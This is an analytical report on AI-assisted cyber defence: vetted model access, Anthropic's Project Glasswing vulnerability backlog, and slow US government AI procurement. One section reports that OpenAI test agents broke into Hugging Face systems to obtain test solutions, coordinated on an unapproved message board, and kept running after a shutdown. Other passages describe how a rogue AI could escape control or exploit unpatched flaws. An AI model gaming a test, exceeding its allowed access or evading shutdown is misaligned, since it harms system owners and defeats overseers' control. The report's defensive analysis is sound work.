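Hugging Face's work in July would fall under Defense Access. An individual applicant needs a paid account, government identification and perhaps a live photograph. An organisation also gives its registration number, describes its security work and confirms that it uses certain account protections. Approval has become faster, at least on paper, since Anthropic's October version of the page aimed to answer applicants within seven business days. AppSec Santa reports an even quicker approval in the spring, when a researcher whom the guardrails blocked one morning had approval that afternoon.

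A two-day wait is short compared with the 18 months that the water agency needs to adopt a new tool, but a defender who applies only after the alarm could spend half of a four-day attack waiting. On many accounts, an administrator must then switch on access for the right people. On some cloud services, Mythos, the version of Anthropic's strongest model for vetted users, becomes available about five business days after approval.

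A security team can apply for approval early, which takes an afternoon of paperwork. But an organisation may not realise it needs approval until a model refuses a request, and the first refusal may well come during an attack. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still find some legitimate work blocked. A team could find out in advance what would be blocked by running a drill with the records of an old attack.

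Some defenders will still need a model of their own. Anthropic may turn down organisations because of the legal environment they work in, or because they mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. The programme also requires most users to let Anthropic keep the data they send so that it can watch for misuse, and a hospital or bank may be unable to agree to that during a break-in. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends planning for the guardrail problem.

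### How far the case carries over to a rogue AI

OpenAI's agents fit the definition of a rogue AI in a limited way. They pursued a goal that the people responsible for them didn't want, but it was a small one. OpenAI concluded that the agents were fixated on the test and broke in to find its solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had approved. But they had little reason to stay at Hugging Face once they had the solutions.

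They were also fairly careful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that whenever the agent sent the company's cloud systems a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An AI that wanted lasting power would have had more reason to hide, come back, and damage what the defenders needed to recover, and Hugging Face might not have removed it by Monday.

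In other respects, the agents were a harder opponent than an escaped rogue AI might be. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and the strongest used a model that no defender could buy, so the attacker's lag in the earlier formula was zero. Hugging Face still found the agents within days and analysed the attack with a model at least three months behind the frontier. This is some evidence that a well-staffed defender can tolerate a short lag.

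OpenAI could also turn the agents off once it knew about them. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too. This wouldn't have worked on a rogue AI that had copied itself to computers its developer didn't control. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

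The bigger obstacle to generalising is that Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it has the computers to run them and staff who know how. GLM 5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Storing each in one byte takes about 750 gigabytes of memory, dozens of times what an office laptop has. One reader of Hugging Face's post asked in the comments whether smaller organisations without such machines were simply "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four small desktop AI computers would be enough for this kind of analysis, which is plausible if the model is compressed.

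So the water agency could probably afford the hardware. It would have more trouble finding someone who could set up the model, judge its findings and answer the phone on a Saturday. It would also have more trouble getting a decision in advance about whether a Chinese model may run on its network. Repairs would be harder for the agency than for Hugging Face, which could close the weaknesses and rebuild its servers at once because it controlled both. The agency mostly runs other people's software on machines that it can't easily stop, and it would have to wait for the developers to supply a patch.

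## Project Glasswing and the backlog of unrepaired software

Many of the patches the water agency waits for come from people it has never heard of. Commercial products often contain open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, and the people who maintain it are often volunteers. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to find flaws in widely used software with AI, so that maintainers and companies could repair them before attackers had similar models. Although this case involves no rogue AI, one that breaks into computers would look for the same flaws as a criminal, and the same patches would stop both.

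### A head start for defenders

The project began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human direction. Anthropic thought nobody yet had strong enough safeguards to sell such a model to the public safely, so it gave access to selected defenders. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 150 more organisations joined in a second wave, including some in water, power and healthcare.

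The defenders' head start may be short. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, they would match it by about November 2026.

Finding the flaws was quick. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in roughly the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. One was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that in August the foundation's staff scanned 230 collections of code in three days with a later Mythos model. The repairs took longer and were still under way when the foundation wrote the report.

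### From a suspected flaw to a patched machine

Anthropic itself also scans open-source software. Claude produces candidates, which are crashes or other signs of a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers have to understand the flaw, design a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release a patch. Finally, everyone who uses the software has to install the patch.

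Anthropic sends Claude's findings without the outside check to maintainers who prefer to see them straight away. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for each stage.

| Stage | Total on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude finds a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers reply | 3,635 |
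| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |
| Users install the patch | Unknown |

The firms had confirmed 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. The other 3,225 went directly to maintainers without this outside check and may include false alarms. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 other flaws. Some of these will have been duplicates, but Anthropic says that many real flaws are still waiting to be reported because it and the firms lack the capacity.

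The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. But they reviewed only 17% of all candidates and gave priority to those that looked most serious, so the rate for the rest could be quite different. Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws also includes those that somebody had already reported and those that maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the faulty code.

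Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports and patched 12%, so the main delay evidently comes after they read a report.

### Nearly four years of repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days it reported 3,491 more flaws, about 21 a day, and maintainers patched 532, about 3 a day. The backlog therefore grew by about 18 flaws a day, reaching 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch on 2 November. Even if Anthropic sent no more reports, maintainers working at the same pace would need about 1,370 days, or nearly four years, to clear it.

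Claude was meanwhile finding about 91 candidates a day. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and review does limit how many reports go out. But patching is even slower, and a report doesn't protect anyone until the flaw is patched. As with the water agency's 60-day repair, the first part of the job has sped up, so the later steps now determine how long the whole job takes.

The estimate of nearly four years is rough, and there are several reasons to think it is too high. One is that some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to have Claude search for the patches and probably misses some.

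Many of the reports were also recent. Under the usual rule, the finder of a flaw keeps it private for up to 90 days while the maintainers work on it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted about 2,300 reported flaws in Anthropic's public records in early September. If those records were up to date, more than half of the reports in the November total were sent in the following two months or so, and the maintainers still had part of the 90 days left to work on them.

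Other reports will never lead to a security patch, because the maintainers decide that the problem is harmless or can't reproduce it. Even if half of the outstanding reports are like this and the pace of patching doubles, the backlog would take about 11 months to clear, which is longer than open-weight models are likely to need to catch up.

The estimate may also be too low. Neither the firms nor the maintainers had yet seen about 28,000 of the candidates. The number of reports may also have grown faster than the published totals suggest. Anthropic lowered its November totals after finding that many reports were duplicates of its own (*About this dashboard*, 2026), and the May total probably still included some of these duplicates.

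As of May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic at the time put the average time to patch such a flaw at two weeks, but if that average covers only the 75 patched flaws, it leaves out the ones that were taking longest.

### Why owners repair their own code faster

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and repaired flaws far more quickly. Its April release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The Decoder reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in April altogether, up from 76 in March, its previous record.

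Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the open-source rate. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't say how many companies took part or how serious the flaws were. But these companies were using Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos Preview, so their greater speed can't have come from a better model.

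Part of the explanation is ownership. A company can assign an engineer to repair a flaw in its own product immediately, but Anthropic has no authority over volunteer maintainers. It has to write to them, convince them that the flaw is real, and wait until they have time to fix it.

Paid staff make a large difference too. Firefox shows that open-source software can be repaired quickly, but more than 100 people contributed to Mozilla's effort, according to VPNCentral's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April* (2026). Mozilla also had the AI write and run a test for each suspected flaw, which spared its engineers many false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that false alarms are especially burdensome for maintainers because anyone can easily generate a plausible report, but disproving it is slow work.

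Disclosure rules also add to maintainers' work. A maintainer who receives a private report can't ask the project's wider community for help without revealing the flaw to attackers, so a few trusted people have to fix it, agree on a publication date, and warn the companies that build on their code. A business repairing a private program can skip most of this.

An open-source patch also has to go through more steps before it is installed. Suppose a small library in the water agency's pump controllers has a flaw. After the library's maintainers release a patch, the controllers' manufacturer has to build and test a new version of its own software, and the agency has to stop the pumps to install it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody will build the new version.

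Money could shorten some of these steps. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers sort and repair the incoming reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Spread over the 4,458 outstanding flaws, that would be about $2,800 each, perhaps enough for a few days of an engineer's time. But the grants also have to cover other people's reports. Another $35 million followed in August, in credits for using Claude on open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The credits can pay for an AI to draft and test a patch, but they can't easily secure more time from the few people who know the code well enough to judge whether the patch is right.

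### Maintainers who ask for fewer reports

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers also receive reports from other senders. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that the project behind curl, a tool for transferring data that many other programs contain, was receiving about 10 new reports a day in October. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them.

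In response, the curl project stopped keeping minor flaws secret. Since 26 October, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Stenberg described the main maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink" of what they could manage. Over 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity, so anyone can now help with most reports, though attackers can read them too. The project is betting that the extra help is worth more than secrecy for flaws that do little harm.

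One of Anthropic's two responses was OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, writes that the unreviewed reports have no fixed 90-day deadline and that a project can pause them at any time. This reduces the load on reviewers, whom Anthropic had identified as a bottleneck, but maintainers must review the reports instead.

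For everyone else, Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, applies to flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027. Before sending a large number to one project, Anthropic will try to agree on a pace that the maintainers can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt. The policy also shortens the deadlines.

| Situation | Target under the 2027 policy |
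|---|---|
| High or critical severity | Public after 30 days, or when there is a patch |
| Lower severity | Public after 45 days, or when there is a patch |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days |
| Maintainer making progress as the deadline nears | 14 more days on request |
| Maintainer silent for 15 days | Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator |
| Full technical details | Usually 30 days after the patch |

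The old deadline was 90 days, so maintainers may receive fewer reports at a time but have only a third as long to deal with each serious one. A short deadline makes sense if other people are likely to find the same flaw soon, since secrecy then protects users for less time. Stenberg thinks this is true of curl, because so many people now have capable models and software to run them. But a volunteer may not have time to meet the deadline, and if she misses it, attackers and defenders learn about an unrepaired flaw on the same day.

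If Anthropic uses its pacing rule to hold back reports when a project is overloaded, the deadlines start later and the maintainers can keep up, but anyone else who finds the unreported flaws can still exploit them. Reporting the most serious flaws first would limit that risk, if Claude and the firms can identify them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

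### VulnCheck's criticism

The harshest assessment of the project so far is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity. He argues that seven months of work and nearly 38,000 findings produced just 217 repairs, which he calls a staggering failure.

Anthropic's own total of 629 patches is nearly three times Garrity's figure of 217. Garrity took his figure from the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual flaws. KIberblick compared the two figures and found that the 629 patches include the 217. Anthropic reveals which project a flaw belongs to only after the disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch under the old policy, so recent repairs may well be missing from the ledger's count.

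That can't easily explain everything, because the ledger had gained only 15 repairs since September. Anthropic may also be slow to update it. Garrity complained in July that the company had added nothing since May, although more than 150 flaws had passed their deadlines. VulnCheck's own research also points to an undercount. It found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, and projects usually publish an entry when they have a repair. The higher total is therefore the better estimate of patches released, though it still covers only about one report in eight.

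Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which it defines as flaws it listed twice itself, rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity thinks the rise shows that other people are finding and repairing the flaws while Anthropic's findings wait. But Anthropic marks a flaw that someone else already knew about as withdrawn, and there were 419 withdrawals for all reasons. The duplicates are better evidence of careless bookkeeping than of lost time, though maintainers who received the same flaw twice wasted effort on it.

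#### What curl made of 45 reports

The curl project joined OSS Scanner because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. Claude rated one medium severity and the other 44 low. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many with a suggested patch.

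When VulnCheck wrote its criticism, the project had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine. By 14 November it considered five of the 45 to be vulnerabilities and almost all of the rest to be ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

This looks very different from Anthropic's test of an early version of the scanner, in which professional testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was wrong. But the test covered only findings of high and critical severity, and Claude had rated none of the 45 findings in curl that highly. Security researchers have also studied curl closely for years, so its remaining flaws may be unusually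 minor. Fixing ordinary bugs still improves the software, but a maintainer who gets 10 reports a day loses time if those bugs are reported as security problems.

KIberblick, which runs a small flaw-finding service, argues that checking flaws carefully before reporting them gets better results. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80% of them. Its average of eight flaws per project is close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports alone may not explain why so few of Anthropic's lead to patches. KIberblick may have chosen more responsive projects or waited longer before counting repairs. Comparing the repair rates of Anthropic's checked and unchecked reports would better test whether checking helps.

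#### Whether the flaws were dangerous

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws, which Garrity takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that newly exploited flaws amounted to about 1.4% of new catalogue entries in the first half of the year. At that rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442. But many of Anthropic's entries are recent, and evidence of an attack often takes months to appear.

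The number would also be low if the project worked. People usually catalogue a flaw once there is a patch, and attackers have less to gain from a flaw that many users have already patched. The 442 are weak evidence about the thousands of reported flaws that remain private and unrepaired, which would be the most useful to a rogue AI.

### Attacks arrive before many users update

A patch protects only the people who install it. Garrity examined 495 flaws whose first known attacks came in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23% of the flaws, down from 29% in 2025, attacks began on or before the day of publication, so no one could have installed a published patch in time.

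Sources agree less on whether early attacks are becoming more common. Garrity found about 200 flaws that attackers had used within a month of publication, nearly the same number as in earlier periods. Rapid7 (2026), which counts only flaws of high or critical severity, found that attackers used 146 newly published ones in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Both could be right if attackers are concentrating on the most serious flaws.

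The Cloud Security Alliance repeats a more alarming claim, that attackers exploit 28.3% of all catalogued flaws within a day of publication. This can't be right if newly exploited flaws amount to only 1.4% of new entries. The 28.3% is probably a share of only the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

Organisations usually install patches more slowly than this. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline listed beside the article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). If those three months start when a flaw is published, attackers begin using about half of the exploited flaws before the typical organisation has patched them. Tenable (2026), drawing on Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the time between a flaw's publication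 and its repair is growing, and that organisations face many more flaws on the US government's list of those they must patch.

Hospitals and utilities are slower still. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that medical devices and industrial control systems often go several months, or even years, between updates, because stopping them is costly and regulators may have to certify each change. At the four-month pace, AI capability doubles three times in a year, so a flaw that only the best model could exploit when the patch was released might be within reach of much weaker models before these systems are patched.

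These measurements come mostly from human attackers, and a rogue AI could be faster. It could find flaws itself instead of waiting for someone to publish them. It could also compare an open-source program before and after a patch to work out what the patch repaired, then attack users who had not yet installed the patch. Human attackers already do this, but a capable AI could do it for hundreds of patches at once. Anthropic's practice of withholding full technical details for 30 days after a patch would then protect users less.

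Governments have begun to write security advice with faster attacks in mind. In a directive this year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended patching within as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous, for instance because attackers are already using it and can automate the attack. An office with modern computers could meet that deadline by installing updates automatically, though a faulty update might disrupt its work. The water agency can't meet it for pumps that it is allowed to stop only one night a month.

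Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs of network activity. The agency could also separate the pump controllers from its office computers, so that an intruder who got in through an unpatched laptop would still face a barrier before reaching the controllers. It can start on most of this without waiting for a maintainer, a manufacturer or a new model.

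## How the US government buys and approves AI

Before an institution can use a new AI model, it has to buy and approve something it has never run, whereas a patch updates a program it already runs. The US federal government publishes a good deal about how long buying and approval take. This case doesn't involve a rogue AI, but the federal agencies that would respond to one have to go through the same steps to get their tools.

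### From a need to a working tool

The water agency is a regional body with its own rules. Suppose instead that a federal agency running dams wants an AI agent to monitor its control systems.

Agency staff first describe what the AI tool must do and check that the agency doesn't already own something similar. Then they need funding, most of which Congress provides for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. Agencies start preparing their requests more than a year beforehand. If Congress misses its deadline, a stopgap law usually holds spending at the previous year's level and rules out most new projects.

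The agency can then hold a competition, or order through a contract that another part of government has already negotiated. A competition takes months, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to stop work on the contract while it waits. Using an existing contract avoids most of this, if it covers the tool the agency wants.

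Next, an official at the agency has to sign an authorisation to operate, which means accepting the risk of running the tool. Most AI models run on the supplier's computers, so the official normally relies on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which reviews such "cloud" services for the whole government. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the buying for other agencies. On the traditional route, a supplier finds an agency willing to sponsor it, documents hundreds of security measures and pays an outside firm to test them. The sponsor reviews the results, and then FedRAMP does. Other agencies can reuse this work, but an official at each one still has to sign an authorisation.

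If the tool handles personal information, privacy staff assess the risks, and the agency may have to publish a notice and give the public 30 days to comment. Lawyers check who may keep the data and whether the supplier may train models on it. Finally, the agency has to train its staff and decide what the tool may do on its own.

### How long approval takes

FedRAMP (2025) wrote that it was "a program operating in crisis" when the 2025 fiscal year began in October 2024. It had approved only just over 350 services in 13 years. Nearly 90 more were waiting, and it planned to finish 50 that year. Its review of the year includes these durations, two of them from a software industry group.

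| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Whole process for a new service, late 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| FedRAMP's final review, late 2024 | More than 1 year, at times nearly 2 |
| Review of a new product (industry group, 2023) | 12 to 18 months |
| Approval of a significant change to an approved product (industry group, 2023) | 4 to 12 months |
| FedRAMP's final review, September 2025 | Under 30 days |

The last row is a large improvement. In August 2025, GSA announced a cut from over a year to about five weeks (GSA, 2025), but this seems to cover only the final review. Suppose the whole process used to take 30 months, including 12 for that review. Cutting the review to one month leaves 19 months, which makes the whole process about 1.6 times faster. If AI capability doubles every four months, a model that was new at the start would be about 27 times weaker than the best model by the end, instead of about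 180 times.

FedRAMP saved some of the time because its board allowed reviewers to focus the final review on giving agencies the information they needed to judge the risks, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. This is sensible where an agency has people who can make that judgement, but elsewhere it may only move the work to people less able to do it.

For AI, the wait for approval of changes may matter more than the wait for first approval, because developers replace their models every few months. Waiting 4 to 12 months for permission to switch models makes an agency's tools two to eight times weaker than they could be. In September 2025, FedRAMP was testing a rule that would let suppliers notify agencies of a significant change instead of asking permission. If replacing the model counts as such a change, agencies could get new models almost immediately, but they would have less opportunity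 to test them first.

Approved products were also often worse than the public ones. FedRAMP found that its own requirements had pushed suppliers to build separate government versions, which were less effective and more expensive. Nearly every service it authorised in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years was one of these versions. An agency could therefore be further behind than one would estimate from the dates alone.

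Most approvals also cost between $69,000 and $400,000, according to GAO figures in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA, OMB lag on FedRAMP improvements, GAO finds* (2024). These figures are rough because agencies had limited data on what they spent, as GAO's *Cloud Security* notes. A large AI company can easily afford this, but a small firm with a good defensive tool might decide not to sell to the government.

### ChatGPT's route into the Defense Department

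The Defense Department has its own security levels for cloud services and the most ambitious target for speed. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release. By the earlier formula, a 30-day delay makes little difference.

The department gives its staff AI mainly through GenAI.mil, a portal for service members, civilian employees and contractors. The dates below show how long ChatGPT took to be added to the portal. They are mostly from Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

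| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public |
| December 2025 | The department launches GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, and officials expect ChatGPT, Grok and Claude to follow soon |
| February 2026 | The department announces that it is adding ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT is due on the portal in early July |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok become available |
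| 22 September 2026 | An official puts the portal's near-daily users at about half a million |

ChatGPT reached the portal almost nine months after December 2025, when the portal already existed and officials wanted ChatGPT on it. OpenAI released at least three newer models in that time (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). If capability doubles every four months, the best AI became about 4.5 times more capable over the same period. ChatGPT had been publicly available for 45 months by then, but that figure exaggerates the delay because OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times.

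The schedule slipped even near the end. In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) gave a debut date in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that turned out to be about eight weeks too early. Both new products had to clear Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle sensitive but unclassified information.

Adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model from an existing one. A better test of the 30-day target will be how long OpenAI's next model takes to reach defence staff on the portal after its release.

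Staff took up the portal quickly once it existed. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior research official, said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the administration took office in January 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of about 3 million had used GenAI.mil, and about one in six used AI nearly every day. A headline published two days after Mazol spoke gives a higher figure, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who had ever used the portal, so the two officials were probably counting differently or one figure was old.

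These numbers measure individuals' use of a chatbot, which was never the slowest part of adoption. The portal's version of ChatGPT is meant for unclassified work that involves many documents, such as planning and administration, and the person at OpenAI who spoke to Vincent gave filling out travel forms as an example. Staff had built 100,000 agents by April, but Harper doesn't report how many they still used or what the agents were allowed to do. Mazol said the department would also extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, where the military might well have to fight an attack on its systems.

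### Attempts to speed up the rest of government

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI. The memorandum on use requires each agency to name a chief AI officer and remove barriers to adoption. Agencies must also test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's rights or safety, before using them, and must train the people who run them. The memorandum on purchasing is meant to keep agencies from depending on one supplier. It also bars suppliers from training public models on private government data without the agency's consent. The memoranda's effect is hard to separate from that of the lower prices and new platforms that followed.

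Under FedRAMP's 20x reform, suppliers prove that a product is secure by reporting measurable outcomes instead of writing long descriptions of their security measures. The reporting relies largely on automated checks that can run continually. In August 2025, GSA (2025) gave priority to AI services that could meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months, and promised to shorten approval from months to a few weeks.

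The reform itself has taken longer. FedRAMP planned to open 20x to everyone by March 2026, but a government shutdown delayed the start of the second phase, according to its timeline. In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was widely available. The first full certification, at the new entry level, came more than 17 months after FedRAMP announced the initiative. At the current pace, AI capability doubles about four times in 17 months.

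Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted the results at the beginning of November.

| Level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (new entry level) | 7 | Not reported |
| Class B (like the old "low") | 0 | 12, including Gemini for Government |
| Class C (like the old "moderate") | 1, Perplexity | About 14, including ChatGPT |
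| Class D (like the old "high") | 0 | Not reported |

Nearly 100 more products were going through the process, including some from Anthropic, and FedRAMP hopes to approve thousands. It says agencies already use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this, so nobody can tell whether faster certification leads to faster use. Perplexity's certificate, for instance, lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its search service, but every other agency still has to decide for itself whether to use it.

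GSA has made purchasing easier through its OneGov deals, in which it negotiates one price for all agencies. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per user and OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency, so agencies needed almost no budget to buy them. But the original deals were due to expire in September 2026. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended its offer to 31 October, while OpenAI's new deal, which runs until the end of 2028, charges agencies a discounted rate based on usage.

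Paying by use makes costs harder to predict, and agents generate far more usage than chatbots do. If a small team used agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do, its usage would cost an agency millions of dollars a year. As soon as an agency starts to rely on AI for serious work, it again faces the budget step that the $1 deals had removed.

GSA credited OneGov with saving $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 each. The 3.5 million seems to include everyone the deals cover, whether or not they use the tools.

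Agencies are also short of computing power and staff. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department doesn't have enough capacity to put AI into everything and needs to match the size of the model to the job. FedRAMP entered the 2026 fiscal year with nearly ten unfilled posts and called hiring its biggest risk. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles* that in August 2026 GSA was preparing to reinstate FedRAMP's director and was giving the Treasury's chief information officer three roles, while the federal chief information officer was about to leave. Faster rules may have little effect if the people who apply them keep changing.

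### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude never became available on GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to put any AI it bought to any lawful use.

In February 2026, President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that agencies began to stop using Claude. The Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Claude from all national security systems.

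This is trust friction between a customer and a supplier. The department feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused work the department considered authorised. Anthropic had no sure way to check how the department would use Claude on networks that outsiders can't see. The contract terms were meant to settle these issues in advance, because neither side could verify the other's conduct afterwards.

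Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin put the government's measures on hold and ruled in August that they were mostly illegal, because they punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage while they were discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work. The other case concerned a different rule, under which the Pentagon had also labelled the company a risk. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon's fear of manipulation was reasonable.

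Since those rulings, the Defense Department has been free to keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. A senior Pentagon official had already said after the California ruling that the label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Civilian agencies can use Claude again. GSA was offering it to them for $1 per user in September, and Anthropic has applied for FedRAMP 20x certification. Anthropic said after the appeals ruling that it was considering seeking further review.

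The practical loss to defence staff is hard to measure, but from December to the end of August, GenAI.mil had only one supplier of commercial models, so its users would have had nothing to switch to if something had gone wrong with Gemini. The dispute also cut the military off from the developer of Mythos, although FedScoop cites reports that parts of the government were using Mythos anyway.

Agencies can also lose a tool much faster than they can gain one. They began dropping Claude almost immediately after the ban, whereas adding ChatGPT to an existing portal took nearly nine months. If a government and its supplier fell out during an attack by a rogue AI, the government could be without a replacement until after the attack ended.

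### Vaintrob's adoption gap

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) makes the most direct argument that slow government adoption is dangerous. The research organisation Forethought published it two days before the White House memoranda. Vaintrob argues that the US government is falling behind business and may become unable to deal with the dangers AI creates, including systems that escape human control. Regulators who can't keep up would also leave AI companies to regulate themselves, which makes it more likely that someone releases an uncontrollable model.

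As evidence, Vaintrob notes that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Officials had complained that adoption was slow. It was also uneven, since the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob mentions signs of progress too. For example, civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023.

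This is weak evidence for such a large claim. Job listings partly reflect that companies build AI products, while agencies mostly buy them. An agency can disclose twice as many uses without getting twice the benefit, and it can use AI well without listing any AI jobs. The surveys are also out of date. More than half of the Defense Department's workforce had tried the new portal within ten months.

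But that growth is in the department that was already furthest ahead, and the figures count individual users. Vaintrob distinguishes giving employees an assistant from changing how an institution works, such as having the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, continuously test for vulnerabilities or the standards institute, NIST, rapidly test new AI systems. A million people using Gemini to draft memos is little evidence that either change is happening. The FedRAMP approval times are better evidence for her view than anything she cites about jobs, because they show how long a supplier could wait even when both it and an agency wanted to go ahead.

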